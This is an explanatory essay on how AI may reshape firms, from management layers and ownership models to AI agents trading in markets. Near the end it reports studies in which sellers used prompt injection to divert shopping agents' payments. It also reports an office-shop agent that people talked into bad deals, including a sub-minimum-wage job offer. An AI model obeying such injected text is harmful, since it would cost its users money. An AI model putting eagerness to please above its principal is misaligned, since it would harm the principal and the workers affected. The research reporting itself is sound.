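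Both companies did cut jobs, but their announcements did not show that AI had taken over the work of the managers who left. To show that, a company would have to publish its management layers and spans of control before and after the cuts, along with a measure of how well teams coordinated without those managers. Comparing Block with companies that grew as fast during the pandemic but use less AI would also help. Executives have a reason to credit AI, because investors would rather hear about a new way of working than about a hiring mistake. Block's share price jumped after its announcement.

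Amazon's target shows that a company can decide to widen spans of control for reasons unrelated to AI. Its managers may then need AI to cope with larger teams. A researcher who later found wide spans and heavy AI use in the same company could easily mistakenly conclude that the AI use came first.

### Small start-ups and fewer freelancers

New firms have no layers to remove. Coyle cites a prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that one person might build a billion-dollar company. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs explain why start-ups may have an advantage. An established firm's processes depend on one another, so changing one may require rebuilding several, which takes people away from production. A start-up can design its processes around AI from the beginning. But if AI is cheap and very capable, competitors can copy what a lone founder has built, making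 a billion-dollar value harder to sustain. Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the paper appeared.

Imas and colleagues say that start-ups have become leaner, but a small payroll does not show how a company gets its work done. A founder with no employees may use AI agents, or she may hire freelancers, rent software and pay a factory to make the product. In the second case she relies heavily on markets to coordinate other people's work. Spending records can help distinguish these arrangements.

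Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used spending records from his employer, Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software to businesses. He tracked what Ramp's customers spent between 2021 and 2025 on AI providers and on online freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr. Firms that had relied most on freelancers before ChatGPT's release adopted AI faster than other firms and cut their spending on freelancers. Among these firms, AI spending rose by about three cents for each dollar that freelancer spending fell.

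AI does not necessarily do the same work for 3% of the price, because that figure leaves out employees' time. Suppose a bakery stops paying a freelance designer $500 and spends $15 on AI. If its manager, who earns $50 an hour, spends two hours writing instructions and fixing mistakes, the total cost is $115. Some firms may also have dropped the freelance work without replacing it.

For this kind of work, the result is evidence against the idea that AI will lead firms to contract out more. The bakery used to buy a finished design and now makes its own with a purchased tool, so the task has moved inside the firm. But online freelancing is a small part of outsourcing, and Stevens's comparison does not cover call centres, component suppliers or long contracts with other companies. Those arrangements have much larger negotiation and monitoring costs, which Coyle expects AI to reduce. Ramp's customers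 may also differ from other firms.

### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that about 70% of their firms used AI. In the same month as the first version of the survey, Coyle wrote that the most reliable surveys still found most firms had not adopted AI. The results probably differ partly because surveys define adoption differently. A firm where a few employees sometimes consult a chatbot may count as a user in one survey but not in another.

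Nine in ten executives said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of about an hour and a half a week, so it is unlikely to have greatly changed how they make decisions.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to reduce employment by 0.7%, over the next three years. Employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%.

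Averages like these can hide changes in who does the work. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, also found little sign of an overall near-term fall in employment. But large companies expected to cut jobs because of AI, while small ones expected modest gains. Routine clerical jobs were declining, and relative demand for skilled technical staff was growing. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, a 2026 review by the International Labour Organization, likewise concludes that large-scale job losses remain limited. It also finds that workers say they save a few per cent of their hours.

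A firm can reorganise without any visible change in its employment or productivity, for instance if a bakery chain's head office takes over decisions from its shops. Gans's model gives a reason to expect such cases, because in it firms may reorganise for very small savings. The surveys therefore do not refute Coyle, who expects the structural change to happen over the next decade. Executives who have not yet reorganised their firms may also misjudge what a reorganisation would achieve.

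Evidence for either of her two directions is still weak. Fewer adverts for managers could mean that firms are becoming flatter, or that they are centralising and using software to monitor staff for headquarters. Suppose AI had learned the Victoria line engineer's habits from maintenance records. The Underground might have kept the same number of engineers and managers, but head office could have started telling the engineers when to grease the wheels. A researcher would have to ask the people involved who decides, as Bloom and colleagues did, to detect that change.

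## Whether AI moves decisions from local managers to headquarters

Hardly anyone has yet recorded who makes each decision before and after a firm adopts AI, so forecasts rest mainly on theory. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the most detailed explanation of why AI might move control to headquarters. They ask who should own a firm's assets once there is "transformative" AI, which could do all the mental work that people do.

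### Two cafés and a headquarters

The analysis starts from the café version of Grossman, Hart and Moore's ownership model, in which two managers and a headquarters put in effort and then bargain over the earnings. Ownership is centralised if headquarters owns both cafés and decentralised if each manager owns her café.

The parties split the earnings by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could join. Headquarters and the two managers can join in six orders. In three of them, a given manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she could earn alone, because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig rule out deals between the two managers without headquarters. In one order, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the other two, she joins last. Her reward for extra effort is therefore one-half of what the effort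 is worth if she works alone, plus one-sixth of what it is worth with headquarters only, plus one-third of what it is worth with everyone.

Who should own the cafés then depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is the factor by which effort becomes more valuable when headquarters controls both cafés instead of one, perhaps because it can plan their baking together. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the value of a manager's effort that she could still earn without headquarters if she owned her café.

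Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort is worth $100 to her and headquarters when they have only her café to work with. If headquarters owns both cafés, the hour is worth λ × $100 to the pair, and one-sixth of that counts towards her reward. If she owns her café, she gets one-sixth of $100 plus half of the α × $100 she could earn alone. The part of her reward that depends on everyone taking part is the same in both cases, because the whole group has both cafés whoever owns them. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if

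λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α

With α = 0.2, coordination has to raise the value of her effort by more than 60% for her to put in more effort under central ownership. She gets about $27 as an owner. Under central ownership, she gets $30 if λ is 1.8 but only $25 if λ is 1.5. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so above the threshold everyone puts in more effort and the firm does better. Below it, central ownership may still be better if the extra effort from headquarters outweighs the managers' reduced effort.

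Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give a practical reason to coordinate through a centre. Ten cafés that deal only with headquarters need ten lines of communication. If they all deal directly with one another, they need 90, counting each direction separately.

### Knowledge that headquarters cannot own

Now suppose a café is worth nothing without its manager's knowledge of local tastes, and nobody can take this knowledge from her. When headquarters bargains with one manager, owning the other café no longer helps, because only its own manager knows how to run it. Her incentive therefore no longer includes the coordination gain. She gets about $17 for her extra hour if headquarters owns the cafés, and still gets $27 if she owns hers. Headquarters has the same incentive either way, since it can earn nothing from a café without its manager. The managers should therefore own the cafés, however large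 λ is. This is Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's formal version of Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot.

They expect AI to weaken that case by letting firms store and transfer local knowledge. AI can read old paper records, learn skills from recordings of people at work, and find patterns that no person would notice, such as signs of fraud among millions of payments. Once headquarters can hold both the knowledge and the ovens, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. Headquarters still has no clear case for owning cafés that gain little from coordination, even if it knows everything their managers know.

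If AI copied a café manager's knowledge well enough, headquarters could run the café without her. She would then have little bargaining power and little reason to learn anything new, although local tastes would keep changing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that AI may give people less reason to invest in their skills, but the formula leaves out this effect. In the model, her effort stays valuable after AI has recorded what she knows, and above the threshold she even works harder under central ownership.

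### How many cafés headquarters can follow

Even with all the knowledge in one place, headquarters may be unable to use it, as Simon pointed out. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore extend the model to a chain of N cafés, of which headquarters can process information about only K. Under central ownership, only those K cafés produce the coordination gain. In a manager's incentive, the weight on working with headquarters becomes (N − 1)/(2(N + 1)), while the weight on working alone stays at one-half. Adding up the incentives of all the managers gives a new condition for central ownership:

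λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With two cafés and enough capacity for both, this is the same as λ > 1 + 3α. The second column of the table applies the formula to ten cafés with α = 0.2.

| Cafés that headquarters can process | λ must exceed | λ must exceed, if managers run the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.22 | 2.22 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 1.49 |
| 8 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

If AI lets headquarters follow all ten cafés instead of five, the gain needed to justify central ownership falls from 149% to 24%. The gain needed depends on headquarters' capacity relative to the size of the chain. If the chain grew to 100 cafés and headquarters could still follow only five, λ would have to be about 24.

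The threshold falls this steeply because the model assumes that when headquarters bargains with the manager of a café it has no capacity for, they can earn nothing from that café. In practice, an overloaded head office would probably leave the café to its manager. If the café then did as well as it would without coordination, λ would only have to exceed 1 + (N/K) × α(N + 1)/(N − 1), as the last column shows. More capacity would still favour central ownership, but going from five cafés to ten would lower the threshold only from 1.49 to 1.24.

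Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have good reason to think that AI raises K, the amount of information headquarters can process. They cite an estimate that people reason consciously at as little as 60 bits per second, whereas by 2025 a language model could take in up to a couple of thousand pages at once and look up facts in much larger collections. But K doesn't measure how long the processing takes. In Van Zandt's model of a chain dividing up its flour, a central office that had all the data still acted on older figures than the regional offices did, so AI would have to shorten that delay as well as raise K.

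### Decisions that might stay local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions would stay outside headquarters. An experienced doctor, for example, may recognise a disease that hardly appears in an AI system's training data, and people can read a customer's face or tone of voice. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI will come to learn from fewer examples, which will confine the human advantage to ever rarer cases. This prediction is close to their starting assumption, since they define transformative AI as able to do all human mental work.

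Communication delays would matter even if machines made every decision. A rover on Mars has to steer itself because a radio signal from Earth takes minutes to arrive, and share-trading programs gain from running close to the exchange. But few businesses need to react within milliseconds. A head office on the other side of the country can change a café's baking plan in plenty of time.

A more general difficulty is that machines cannot write complete contracts either, because AI systems that react to one another create situations nobody planned for. An AI agent running a café may therefore need authority to act when its instructions do not cover what has happened. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig answer that a single strong AI agent often does better than several working together, which would reduce the need to divide authority among agents.

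Laws can also keep decisions from being centralized. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can stop a company from pooling its data, and licensing rules can require a human pilot or doctor. Even without such laws, people may want a human judge to pass sentence or a human therapist to listen to them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not dispute these exceptions but expect all of them together to cover a shrinking share of the economy as machines become faster and more capable.

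They also concede that local decisions may work better during turbulence or rapid innovation, and that centralisation may not rise steadily. Hayek would have seen the point about turbulence as central, because he thought that economic problems arise only when something changes. If AI makes markets change faster, local managers could keep their advantage for a long time.

### Knowledge can also flow outwards

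Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mostly consider knowledge that moves from the cafés to headquarters. In a published comment on their work, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb points out that in many franchises the tacit knowledge is at headquarters. The local owner can already learn how to run the shop from a franchise manual, while people at headquarters have the skills to market the brand and manage suppliers. If AI can copy those skills, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and plan her stock without joining a chain.

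Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this possibility but argue that headquarters still has the advantage if λ is high and α is low. But copying head office's skills would change those numbers. An owner who can do her own marketing and forecasting can earn more alone, which raises α. In the example, raising α from 0.2 to 0.4 would lift the threshold from 1.6 to 2.2.

Businesses can also coordinate without a common owner. Goldfarb cites Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provide payments, logistics and data analysis to independent sellers who run their own businesses. Suppose such a platform raised the value of the café manager's extra hour with headquarters from $100 to $140, even when she owned the café, without changing the $20 she could earn alone. Ignoring the platform's fee, λ would then have to exceed 2.0 instead of 1.6. Central ownership adds less if managers can get part of the coordination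 gain without it.

Whether local owners benefit depends on who can get the best AI. Goldfarb expects it to spread widely, as personal computers and mobile phones did, and notes that about 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. He adds that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no particular reason to expect otherwise. Competition among AI developers would help local owners get good AI, as would models that anyone can download. A chain might keep its advantage if it alone had the sales records needed to make a model useful.

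Some of the disagreement is about what counts as centralisation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Altman's prediction of a billion-dollar company with one employee as a sign of growing concentration. Goldfarb thinks such a company could equally be a sign of radical decentralisation, because one person would be competing with large corporations. Thousands of these companies would spread decisions across the economy, even though one person would make all the decisions in each.

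### Can AI revive central planning?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that economists should reconsider Hayek's argument as it applies to whole economies, not only to firms. Goldfarb doubts that the model can support this extension to whole economies. In the model, the parties choose their ownership arrangement together, and there are no rival firms, no market prices and no government that can impose a plan.

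Economists in Hayek's tradition object that much of the knowledge a planner needs does not exist until people trade. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes information, which people already have, from knowledge that arises only when they act in a particular situation. AI can collect information, but nobody can collect that kind of knowledge in advance. For example, a bakery owner may not know what she would pay for a better oven until someone offers her one and she has to decide what to give up for it.

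Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, uses the Walkman as an example of demand that more survey data would not have revealed, because it partly came from the product itself. In 1979 Sony's surveys showed no demand for a portable tape player that could not record. Co-founder Akio Morita launched it anyway, and people found that they wanted one. But Morita made this decision at the top of Sony, against the objections of almost everyone below him. The story supports letting companies try things at their own risk, but it does not show that they should leave decisions to local managers.

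In Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, the economist Lynne Kiesling argues that a computer can find the cheapest way to reach a goal, but people's preferences determine which trade-offs are worth making. This limit is a serious problem for a planner who has to choose between a railway and a hospital, but a smaller one for a café chain, which can tell its software to maximise profit using market prices for flour and labour.

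Like Mises, Davidson accepts that companies can plan as long as outside markets supply those prices, so the objection is much stronger against planning an economy than against planning within a company. He expects AI to produce more planning inside firms, but not necessarily better planning. Headquarters can also create knowledge, for example by testing a new cake in ten of a chain's shops and comparing the profits. But the chain still depends on rivals to try ideas it has rejected, and an economy run by one planner would have no rivals. AI could therefore move many decisions to head offices without bringing a planned economy any closer.

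Computerised planning has never been cleanly tested. According to Cosmos Institute, Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, but they balked at the cost of more than $1 trillion in today's money. Chile began a smaller scheme using telex machines in 1971, but the 1973 coup ended it.

Simulations can compare central planning and markets directly, but Hayek's objection applies to them from the start. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) compared a simulated planner with simulated markets in artificial economies with 150 industries. He scored each system by its losses, which included unmet needs, inequality and pollution. The planner's average loss was about 0.10, compared with 0.31 for an ordinary market and 0.27 for an improved one.

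Fernández Salguero warns that this does not show that planning is superior. He gave the planner a full table of what each industry needs from the others, but the simulated firms did not use it. In one typical run, about 41% of industries had no firm. New products could not appear, because he represented innovation only as a penalty in the score. A fairer simulation could give firms and planners the same facts, but to test Hayek's claim, it would also have to let them discover things that its designer had not written in.

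### Evidence from forecasting software

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write that there is already clear evidence of economic decisions moving towards the centre. Their evidence comes mostly from older technology, such as the systems at Mrs. Fields and Walmart, and from rising concentration across industries. They also cite the growth of "roll-ups", in which private equity firms buy many small businesses, such as opticians or car washes, and combine them. Purchases that add to a company the investor already owns rose from 43% of private equity buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020. This share measures ownership, the subject of their model, but investors may build such chains to gain bargaining power or borrow more cheaply, whether or not software helps them manage the businesses better.

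A study of factories by Eva Labro, Mark Lang and Jim Omartian comes closer to the question. It used US Census data from 2010 and 2015 on more than 25,000 plants to examine predictive analytics, software that uses past data to forecast such things as demand and product defects. Plants that used it more left their managers fewer decisions on hiring, pay, pricing and investment, according to the Kenan Institute's *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor*. These plants also seemed to need fewer managers, and tied bonuses and dismissals more closely to targets. Labro explains that the data can replace what only the plant manager used to know, which is the mechanism in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model.

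Lehmann (2026), in *HR analytics*, found instead that Swiss organisations that used software to analyse data about their staff had more decentralised decisions, on both everyday and strategic matters. Lehmann suggests this may be because the software can give local managers new information, and because it can show headquarters how hard people are working, which makes it safer to let them decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model leaves out this second reason, since it assumes that better information at the centre never makes headquarters more willing to trust a manager.

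The two results may both be right, because one concerns American factories and the other concerns how Swiss organisations manage staff. Both are associations, so the software may not have caused the difference in who makes decisions. A company that already prefers central control may buy forecasting software to exercise it, and one that trusts its managers may give them better tools. Bloom and colleagues found that ERP systems gave plant managers more autonomy. Together, the three findings suggest that whether decisions move to headquarters depends on what the software does and who receives its output.

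None of this evidence covers AI that can do all human mental work, since the older systems left unusual decisions to people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI, and propose that researchers test whether firms centralise decisions after adopting it.

Such a test would need to run for several years. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) proposes that centralisation can reinforce itself, because a headquarters that controls more decisions collects more data, which improves its AI and justifies taking over more decisions. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, firms that look alike soon after adopting AI could end up organised very differently.

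### When economic control becomes political power

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralised firms could also gain political power. Large companies can afford more lobbying, and they gain more from each favourable law. Companies whose AI systems answer questions and summarise the news can also influence what voters know. If AI reduces the rewards for learning, people may gradually study less, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research linking education to political participation and stable democracy. They treat the size of this effect as an open question. They think the danger depends more on whether those in charge are accountable than on centralisation itself.

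The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) argues that concentrated power would be dangerous even if an AI planner could do everything a market does. His example is the famine that killed about five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. In his view, Stalin had enough information to feed them but used it to extract as much grain as possible, a policy that better data would have made more effective.

Goldfarb notes that spreading AI widely could also make cyberattacks, misinformation and advanced weapons available to more people. Developers also disagree about how far to spread control over the models. *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, published in 2026 by the AI company Thinking Machines, uses Hayek's argument to call for models that each organisation can own and retrain with its own knowledge. The company markets itself on that kind of customisation, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.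 But the paper raises the problem that a few laboratories now decide the values of models that everyone uses, regardless of who owns the cafés.

Acemoglu makes a similar point about information. Many independent firms could keep their decision rights but take advice from the same one or two models, whose developers would then influence them all. He concludes that governments may have to regulate AI companies to preserve the decentralisation Hayek wanted, although people have long used Hayek's work to argue against regulation.

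## AI agents as buyers, sellers and negotiators

A café owner can let an AI agent search for suppliers and haggle with them, but keep the right to choose among them. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) examine what would happen to markets if many people did this. They think agents could greatly reduce transaction costs.

People will want agents for the results they get. An agent may choose better than its user would, or it may choose slightly worse but save her a lot of effort. Suppose the café owner could save $60 by comparing flour mills' prices, but it would take her three hours. She values her time at $30 an hour, so she doesn't bother. If an agent charges $2 and finds a saving of only $50, she gains $48. Shahidi and colleagues think tasks like this, which people would otherwise never attempt, may matter more than the ones agents take over from people.

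They expect agents to spread first where people already pay a human agent or use a matching website, as in housing and recruitment. A family may buy a home once a decade from people who deal in property every day, and an agent that draws on millions of past sales could make up for the family's inexperience. But an agent can sell a home more easily than it can buy one. A seller cares mainly about price and speed, while a buyer also cares about schools, commuting time and much else, and may be unable to explain all of these preferences. The agent can misread any of them, so it has to judge when to ask.

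Agents could also bargain for longer. People often settle because haggling takes up their time. For example, an agent acting for a tenant can negotiate with many landlords at once and start more than a year before the tenancy begins.

### Why cheaper markets need not shrink firms

Shahidi and colleagues predict large shifts in what firms make and what they buy, but they don't predict the direction. Under Coase's rule, the direction depends on how much agents reduce the cost of organising work inside the firm as well as the cost of arranging it in the market. For example, if bookkeeping costs the same to perform whoever does it, but costs $30 to arrange in the market and $20 to organise inside, a bakery would do it in-house.

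| | Cost of arranging it in the market | Cost of organising it inside | What the bakery does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $30 | $20 | Keeps the work inside |
| AI helps a lot inside the firm | $10 | $5 | Keeps the work inside |
| AI helps less inside the firm | $10 | $12 | Buys the service |

In both AI cases, the cost of using the market falls by two-thirds. The bakery initially saves $10 by doing the work itself, so it switches to the market only if the market cost falls by over $10 more than the inside cost. When the inside cost falls to $5, the market cost falls by only $5 more, so the bakery keeps doing the work itself. When the inside cost falls to $12, the market cost falls by $12 more, and the bakery switches.

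Cheaper coordination can also lead a firm to take on work that nobody did before. Suppose a weekly analysis of unsold cakes would bring a bakery $15 more than it costs to carry out. If organising it within the firm costs another $20, and arranging for an outsider to do it costs another $30, the bakery won't have it done. If those costs fall to $5 and $10, the bakery does the analysis itself and becomes slightly larger, even though using the market has also become much cheaper.

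### Who provides the agent

A shopper might use her own agent on every website, or each website might lend her one. Shahidi and colleagues compare the second arrangement to borrowing shoes at a bowling alley. A "bowling-shoe" agent needs no setup and can use the platform's own data, but it may steer her towards products that earn the platform more, and it may ignore shops elsewhere. A "bring-your-own" agent keeps her preferences from site to site and can compare all the sites, but a platform can slow it down or block it. Andrey Fradkin, who co-wrote the paper, was working for Amazon at the time.

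An agent's incentives also depend on who pays for it. Human agents often charge a percentage of the sale because the best ones are scarce and a commission makes them try harder. Software costs almost nothing to copy and needs no reward, so AI agents should be much cheaper. But if extra computing power wins better deals, people may spend heavily on it when a lot is at stake. Other agents may be free and funded by advertising, which would give their providers a reason to favour the advertisers.

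In a published comment, *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, David Rothschild predicts that consumers will have their own agents. He expects these to communicate directly with businesses' agents. He doubts they will click through websites built for people, as today's agents do, because businesses dislike this and are already restricting it. With direct communication between agents, switching sellers could cost almost nothing, unless large platforms stop agents from communicating outside their own systems. Those platforms would keep their customers and most of the gains. But Rothschild accepts that closed platforms are popular partly because they keep out bad actors, so an open network of agents would need another way to establish trust.

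He also questions whether agents will matter most for big decisions such as buying a home, which are the ones that justify adding an agent to an existing process. He thinks that once businesses redesign their processes around agents, larger gains may come from huge numbers of purchases worth less than a cent each, which no person would take the time to approve.

### Crowded markets and hidden prices

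An agent can send one more job application with almost no effort from its user, but someone has to read it. Suppose a bakery used to get 40 applications for a job and spent five minutes on each, or a little over three hours. If agents write tailored letters for everyone and 400 arrive, reading them all takes about 33 hours. If the bakery reads only 40 at random, it has a 10% chance of seeing the best one. Every applicant has acted sensibly, yet hiring has become harder. The effort of using a market therefore depends on how many other people use agents, as well as on how good the agents are.

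Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for actions that used to be free, such as posting a message or listing an item. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge automated visitors to read their pages.

Sellers can also make prices harder to compare. If agents rank mills by the advertised price of a sack, a mill can cut that price and add charges for pallets and delivery later. Large differences remain between the prices of similar products, although many economists expected the internet to shrink them. Easier search can even raise prices when products differ, because a customer who has found exactly what she wants is less willing to switch for a discount. Agents that match people to products more closely could strengthen this effect.

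Other pricing methods rely on customers' inattention. Cowen (2026), in *The economics of agents*, quotes Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, who points out that shops can no longer reserve discounts for people who take the trouble to look if every agent finds every coupon. People who forget to cancel subscriptions would also stop subsidising everyone else. Collison is unsure who would gain overall, but he expects better products to sell more if agents research every purchase thoroughly. These predictions assume that agents act in the customer's interest.

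### Markets that people find too demanding

Some market designs work well in theory but are too demanding for the people who use them. In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a way to match two groups, such as apprentices and bakeries. Each apprentice applies to her favourite bakery. Each bakery provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. A bakery can later drop its applicant for one it prefers. When the rejections stop, no apprentice and bakery would both prefer each other to the match they have. Apprentices also cannot gain by misstating their preferences.

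Each apprentice has to rank the bakeries for the method to work, and nobody can rank 1,000 of them. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent could produce an apprentice's ranking from a paragraph about what she wants and from patterns in what she has looked at. The match would then be only as good as the ranking. If the agent underestimates how much she dislikes early mornings, she may get a job that would suit someone else.

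Agents could also ask questions that people are afraid to ask. A job applicant may want to know about maternity leave but worry about what asking would reveal. If every applicant's agent asks all the permitted questions and passes on only the answers relevant to that applicant, the employer learns nothing about any one applicant from the questions.

### What AI shoppers choose

Shahidi and colleagues expect capable agents to resist nudges and to consider far more options than a person could. Experiments with models from 2025 support neither expectation.

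Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shopping website for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* and had each of three models choose products nearly 4,000 times. They varied the products' positions on the page, labels, prices and ratings. The table shows how often each model would choose a product after one change, if the model would otherwise choose that product 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
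|---|---|---|---|
| A "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| An "Overall Pick" label from the website | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| An average rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The researchers also calculated what the website's endorsement is worth to a seller. In their statistical model, each product has a score, and the chance that an agent chooses it is proportional to e raised to that score. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label adds 1.060 to the score, while price lowers it by 1.623 × ln(price). A seller with the label can therefore multiply its price by

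e^(1.060/1.623) ≈ 1.92

before the label's advantage disappears. In other words, it can charge 92% more without losing sales. The figure is 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a platform could steer even a shopper's own agent through the labels it awards.

A product's position on the page also affected how often the models chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was at the bottom right, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position hardly helped, and the bias persisted when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list. Sellers can exploit such biases. When another model rewrote one product's description without inventing any features, the product's share of sales did not clearly change in three-quarters of cases, but in the rest it often rose sharply, by as much as 24 percentage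 points for a phone cover.

People also favour products at the top of a page and trust endorsements, and the study did not compare the models with human shoppers. Rothschild complains that researchers often judge agents against a nearly all-knowing chooser instead of the people the agents would replace. But agents' habits may affect markets more than people's do, because many shoppers may use the same model. Allouah and colleagues found that agents often concentrated on a few products and ignored the rest, and that a model update could suddenly shift sales between products.

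*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* likewise reports that prices, ratings and psychological nudges substantially shifted agents' choices. Economists usually attribute such biases in people to limited attention and memory, but agents show the same biases without those limits.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers put agents on both sides of a simulated market. In one version, 100 AI customers ordered from 300 AI restaurants. Each customer wanted particular dishes and one or two features such as parking. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the dishes' average price, and any other order was worth nothing. If the dishes cost $20 on average, a customer who paid $18 for them would gain $22 at a suitable restaurant but lose $18 at an unsuitable one.

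GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave them the three best matches. With an ordinary keyword search, the leading models still did better than a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. But models chose worse when they had more search results. When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (which the researchers had set to reason very little) and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants, however many they could see.

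The models also took the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third, which in Simon's terms is satisficing. If real agents did the same, restaurants would gain more from answering quickly than from cooking better food. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this pattern may also explain why extra options made results worse, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable restaurants is more likely to get its first offer from one of them.

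Some restaurants cheated by claiming false awards, inventing reviews or spreading scare stories about competitors. Others used prompt injection, adding text that posed as an instruction to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, while GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the cheating restaurant after a prompt injection. All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may shop better, but the differences between the tested models suggest that the choice of agent can matter a great deal to its user.

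### Bargaining through unequal agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured such a gap using real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees each received a budget of $100 and told an AI interviewer what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded without consulting them and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and the employees exchanged goods based on the deals made in one of them. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 through an Opus agent and $38 through a Haiku agent. On average, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Opus users also completed about two more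 deals each.

The people with Haiku did not seem to notice their worse deals. They rated the fairness of Haiku's deals 4.06 on average, against 4.05 for Opus's, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Customers usually leave a supplier who serves them badly, but are unlikely to if they cannot tell. Published benchmarks would help, although developers might train their agents to do well on the tests. Businesses could face the same problem. A small bakery with a weak agent would pay more to use the market than a chain with a strong one, and might not know why.

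The participants were volunteers who traded with colleagues, so they had little reason to deceive one another. Instructing an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for higher asking prices.

In other settings, a tough agent could get its owner a better deal. Hadfield and Koh recall the economist Thomas Schelling's point that people can gain by sending a negotiator whose incentives differ from their own, for instance one who is less desperate to agree. Suppose a batch of flour costs a mill $60 and is worth $100 to a bakery, so a deal creates $40 of value. If they split it equally, each gains $20. If the bakery's agent refuses any deal that gives the bakery less than $30, and the mill's agent gives in, the bakery gains $30. But if both owners program their agents this way, no deal is possible and the $40 is lost. Since owners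 can, in theory, give an agent whatever preferences they like, Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom.

Irrelevant instructions can also affect the price. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), researchers told agents to adopt an emotion before they haggled over consumer products. Buyers told to be happy got about 10% off, a smaller discount than buyers told to be fearful.

Agents can also be too eager to please. In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude ran small shops in offices. An earlier version had lost money, but loss-making weeks largely disappeared after Anthropic introduced newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for its stock, and told it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Employees could still talk it into bad decisions. It was ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until someone explained that American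 law bans such contracts. It also offered an employee security work at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic suspects that the agent acted like a friend who wants to be nice because developers train models to be helpful.

### When agents' mistakes change prices

If many agents misread their users' wishes, prices may change, and then people who shop for themselves will also pay the wrong price. Hadfield and Koh's conditions for reliable prices are that buyers are small and that errors are independent and average out to zero. A simple model shows why both conditions matter.

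Suppose each of N households buys a − p sacks of flour, where p is the price in dollars and a measures how much that household wants flour. If mills supply S sacks in total, the price at which they sell them all is

p = (average of a) − S/N

If agents misjudge a, the price therefore moves by the average of their errors. Suppose the errors are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $5. With 10,000 households, the standard deviation of the price is $5/√10,000, or 5 cents. With four households it is $2.50, because fewer errors offset one another.

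Now suppose the agents share a model, so that a tenth of the variance in their errors is common to all of them. With 10,000 households, the standard deviation of the price becomes

5 × √(0.1 + 0.9/10,000) ≈ $1.58

Adding more households barely reduces it, because part of the error is common to all of them. If every agent overestimated what flour is worth to its household by $5, the price would rise by the full $5.

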